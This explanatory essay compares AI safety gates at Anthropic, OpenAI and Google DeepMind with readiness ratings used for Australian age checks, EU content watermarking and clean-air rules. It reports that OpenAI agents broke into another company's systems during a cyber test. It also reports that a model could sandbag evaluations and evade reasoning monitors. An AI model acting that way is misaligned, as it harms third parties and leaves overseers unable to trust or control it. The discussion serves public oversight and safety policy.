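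At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. Under the version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next, then tell the board. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

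The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

| Company | Who weighs the evidence | Who decides | If the safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Senior management, overseen by a board committee | No release at High; no further development at Critical |
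| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay in certain competitive situations, otherwise at the company's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts | A company governance body | No general release until that body accepts the safety case |

At all three companies, people who work for the developer make the decision. GAO would not call this a formal assessment. The Pentagon's programme managers also have a large role in assessing their own technology, but an official outside the programme reviews the result.

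Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter than its current one. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk better than Anthropic has. If a close rival has weak safeguards, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

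The company's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but a conditional commitment is weakest when competition is strongest, which is also when managers will most want to go ahead. Anthropic's safety staff could cite an unconditional promise to pause when they were under pressure, much as a programme manager can cite a low readiness level. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

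The definitions also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of them revised a capability threshold after the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers had found the AI research threshold ambiguous, since "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to the models or to the researchers' productivity. The July version added that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. These clarifications are reasonable, and the company publishes a log of them, but they are awkward because an assessment team is supposed to agree on its definitions before it sees the results, and Anthropic was redefining this threshold as its models approached it. In February it had admitted that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

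### OpenAI's gate in use

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, some of its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in response. Then a new model, Astra, did unusually well on internal tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

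Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and moved risky work into more isolated systems, while smaller-scale training continued. It also had other AI systems monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the monitored activity.

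On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The large training run had restarted four days earlier. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

This gate had some force, since OpenAI acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, as the rule for dangerous capabilities recommends, and accepted delays as a result. But the halt rule never visibly applied to a model that OpenAI had formally rated Critical, because the rating came at the same time as the finding that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had also predicted in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Axios published *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

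Much of the published evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation of the exercise that had gone wrong, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but they don't establish whether the safeguards are good enough to pass a gate. An assessor would want to know what share of attacks OpenAI is prepared to let through all the layers together, and "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify one.

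One layer, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning, had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and the company considers the model's good behaviour the main protection. That makes the behavioural tests very important, but a model that can hide a deliberate failure is harder to test. To its credit, OpenAI published all this on the day of release, so outside readers can see the weakness, though they can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group gave it the right weight.

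### What outside access adds

In May 2026, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly.

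METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its next report. Its staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

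This access revealed a difference that outsiders could not otherwise have noticed. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The private version also called the estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it sounded much surer than the company was. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but disagreed with the company about how close those models were to the threshold.

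METR's figures leave it unclear whether progress has reached Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling in speed. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's main index of ability since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The threshold lies inside both ranges. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration is even more uncertain.

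Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what evidence is missing, but cannot use that evidence to form its own judgement.

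Anthropic's stated reason was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing how one company did it could make things worse. Weapons auditors face a similar problem, and they let cleared officials read what the public cannot. However, GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, while METR had access by invitation. Giving a second organisation the same access would also help, since GAO calls an assessment reliable only if others could repeat it.

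Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it largely decides whether the review is required. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. The rules for reviewers are good. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, the trust must approve them, and they can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

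### Readiness levels for age checks in Australia

Australia has used technology readiness levels directly to prepare for a law that required social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts from 10 December 2025. The government first funded a trial of technologies that check people's ages. At the end of August, it published the main report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation that certifies age checks.

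The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government. Some match a user to an identity document, some estimate age from a face or hand movements, and others infer it from information a company already holds. Vendors wrote practice statements describing what their products could do, and the trial tested those claims against its own criteria. It also gave each participant a readiness level. Biometric Update reports that the trial called level 7 "Integrated Pilot System Demonstrated".

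Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* reports that 21 of 29 providers that verify age received a high rating of level 8 or 9. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* found that every provider at level 7 or above could eventually build its system into a customer's sign-up process, and that these providers' practice statements fairly reflected their products. The first finding is nearly true by definition, because a provider at level 7 has already demonstrated an integrated pilot. The second is more useful to a buyer, though some providers had to clarify or develop their statements during the trial.

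A parent can't learn from either finding how often the checks get a child's age wrong. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025 that face-based estimates in the trial came within 18 months of students' true ages in 85 per cent of cases. If the remaining errors fall evenly on both sides, about 7.5 per cent of children aged fourteen and a half would look 16 or older to the software, and the same share of people aged seventeen and a half would look under 16. A product with these error rates could deserve level 9, because a readiness level does not measure performance. A platform can reduce one kind of mistake by asking anyone who looks close to 16 for documents, but it then has to collect more documents.

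Others also made the trial's conclusion stronger when they repeated it. The report's main finding was that age checks "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively". Dundas Lawyers' *Federal Government releases report into age verification trials* points out that the report said it was neutral on policy and recommended no regulations. The government announced that the technology "is effective in protecting young Australians" from unsuitable content, an effect on children's lives that a product trial could hardly establish. A 2025 National Law Review newsletter summed up the result in its title, *Age Assurance Technology Reaches Maturity*.

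The sharpest criticism came from Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose chair, John Pane, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the preliminary findings. The group complained of gaps and of "technology friendly claims", some of which it thought the trial's own evidence contradicted, and it felt vindicated by the final report. A privacy campaigner might be expected to dislike age checks, but the organisation that ran the trial also has an interest, because it makes its money by certifying them. GAO advises that where every expert has ties to the industry, a separate board should review the work. Pane's resignation is a sign that the review did not satisfy everyone on the trial's board.

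In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under the new law. This shows that platforms could act on a large scale, but calculating a failure rate would require counting the children who still had accounts and the older users who had wrongly lost theirs. Real use is harder than a trial because teenagers want to get around the checks and tell one another what works.

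### Marking AI content "as far as technically feasible"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can detect it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The Act does not specify a level of readiness that marking techniques must reach. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

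The legal phrase matters because the techniques are uneven. A file can carry a signed label saying how somebody made it, but a screenshot discards the label. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the model leans towards green. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. In unmarked text of *n* tokens about half are green, so the detector calculates

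*z* = (green tokens − *n* ÷ 2) ÷ √(*n* ÷ 4)

and treats a high *z* as evidence of a watermark. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 5.7, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. Now suppose that somebody has another model reword the passage, leaving a quarter of the pattern intact. The expected count falls to 110 and *z* to 1.4, and nearly one unmarked text in ten would score as high. A passage of 2,000 tokens that lost as much of its pattern would still have a *z* of 4.5, so length helps.

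Watermarking therefore has at least two levels of readiness. The evidence that a company can mark what its own product writes and detect it later, if nobody interferes, comes from ordinary use, and Google already watermarks text from Gemini. Level 5 looks generous for the claim that the mark survives a person who wants to remove it, particularly from short texts. People who run an open model on their own computers can also switch the watermark off. The law is most useful against careless or casual deception, and somebody planning a fraud will probably get round it.

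The Commission has been drafting a code of practice to explain what Article 50 requires. The first draft, from December 2025, says that no single technique is good enough and calls for several layers, such as signed labels and an invisible watermark. The watermark may survive a screenshot that discards the label, but a determined person can remove both.

Unlike a fixed level, a "technically feasible" standard becomes stricter as techniques improve, without anyone having to amend the law. But companies know the most about what is feasible and benefit from a low estimate, so a regulator needs its own test results to avoid having to accept the companies'.

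A separate EU code, published in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires more proof from companies that sign it. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must also show that their safeguards withstand attacks, including jailbreaks. Usually they have to bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or the company looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Signatories generally update the report for their most capable models at least every six months.

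The code specifies no failure rate, and each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. This resembles the companies' frameworks with a regulator added, and not by coincidence. GovAI describes those frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. OpenAI (2026) has since published another document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. The important change is that someone outside the company can read its argument and object to it.

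### Waiting for technology or forcing it

American regulators have faced a similar question under clean-air law for more than fifty years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for new industrial plants based on the best system for reducing emissions that has been "adequately demonstrated", after considering cost. In the 1970s the courts decided that a system need not already be in routine use. The agency may project from existing technology what plants will be able to achieve, but it may not rely on speculation.

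That phrase has been hard to apply to carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust so that operators can store it underground. GAO reported in 2010 that the Department of Energy, which was paying for much of the research, did not rate the maturity of these technologies in a standard way, so it could not tell policymakers how close they were to use. Officials were discussing limits on emissions from coal without agreement on whether the main technology for meeting those limits worked at full scale. GAO recommended that the department start using a standard rating.

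In 2015 the EPA decided that partial carbon capture had been adequately demonstrated for new coal plants, relying heavily on one unit at Boundary Dam in Canada that had started the year before. In 2024 it based limits for coal plants expected to run long-term on capturing 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide. In 2025, under another president, the EPA proposed repealing that rule. Although the evidence had changed relatively little, one of its reasons was that 90 per cent capture had not been adequately demonstrated.

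Readiness ratings could have narrowed that dispute but not ended it, because it was also about money and climate policy. The claim that carbon capture works might deserve level 8 or 9 based on one working unit, but the claim that a typical coal plant can capture 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide all year at an affordable cost would get a lower rating.

A rule based on unready technology may be impossible to obey, and the regulator then has to choose between closing plants and backing down. But if regulators wait, companies have little reason to finish a technology that would cost them money. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade, before carmakers had a device that could do it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The full standards took effect several years late, but carmakers probably would not have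 moved as quickly without the deadline.

Technology forcing worked for car emissions partly because tailpipes are easy to test and a car that exceeds its limit does only a little harm. Watermarking is similar in that a single failure does only a little harm. A watermarking technique that identifies half of all fake images is still useful, so regulators can reasonably require the best available technique and tighten the standard over time.

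A safeguard against biological weapons is different, because a company may use it to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without it. If the law required only the best feasible safeguard, the company could release the model even if that safeguard was poor, and the public would bear the risk until the technique improved. A rule that forbids release until the safeguard passes an agreed test waits for the technology to be ready. It also pushes the developer to improve the technology, because delay hurts the developer and gives it a strong reason to spend money on the safeguard. Anthropic's objection about careless rivals is much weaker when a law binds all of them, though it still applies to rivals in other countries.

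### When a rating becomes official

Making a rating official gives companies a reason to satisfy the assessor instead of fixing the technology. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could file every report on time and pass even if attackers had got past its classifier months earlier. The review still has some value because missed procedures are often the first sign of trouble, but it becomes a formality if regulators or customers treat a pass as evidence that the safeguards work.

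Official ratings also tend to favour established companies. An age-check firm needs customers to reach the top levels, and it may not get them without a top rating. OpenAI can spend a fifth more computing on monitoring its agents, and Anthropic can keep outside reviewers supplied with data and interviews for eleven weeks. A small developer might not be able to do either. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so exempting models with weak capabilities would make more sense than exempting companies with few staff. Clean-air law has favoured incumbents in another way, by setting strict limits on new plants that gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty ones running.

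A rating can also stay in use after its evidence is out of date. The Australian trial released preliminary findings in June 2025. If its ratings were valid for six months at most, as GAO's experts would advise, the earliest expired in December, when the age limit took effect. Vendors can keep quoting them for years, while they update their products and tools for faking a face on camera improve. A regulator could prevent this by printing the product's version, the claim and an expiry date next to the rating, and by treating the product as unrated once that date passes.
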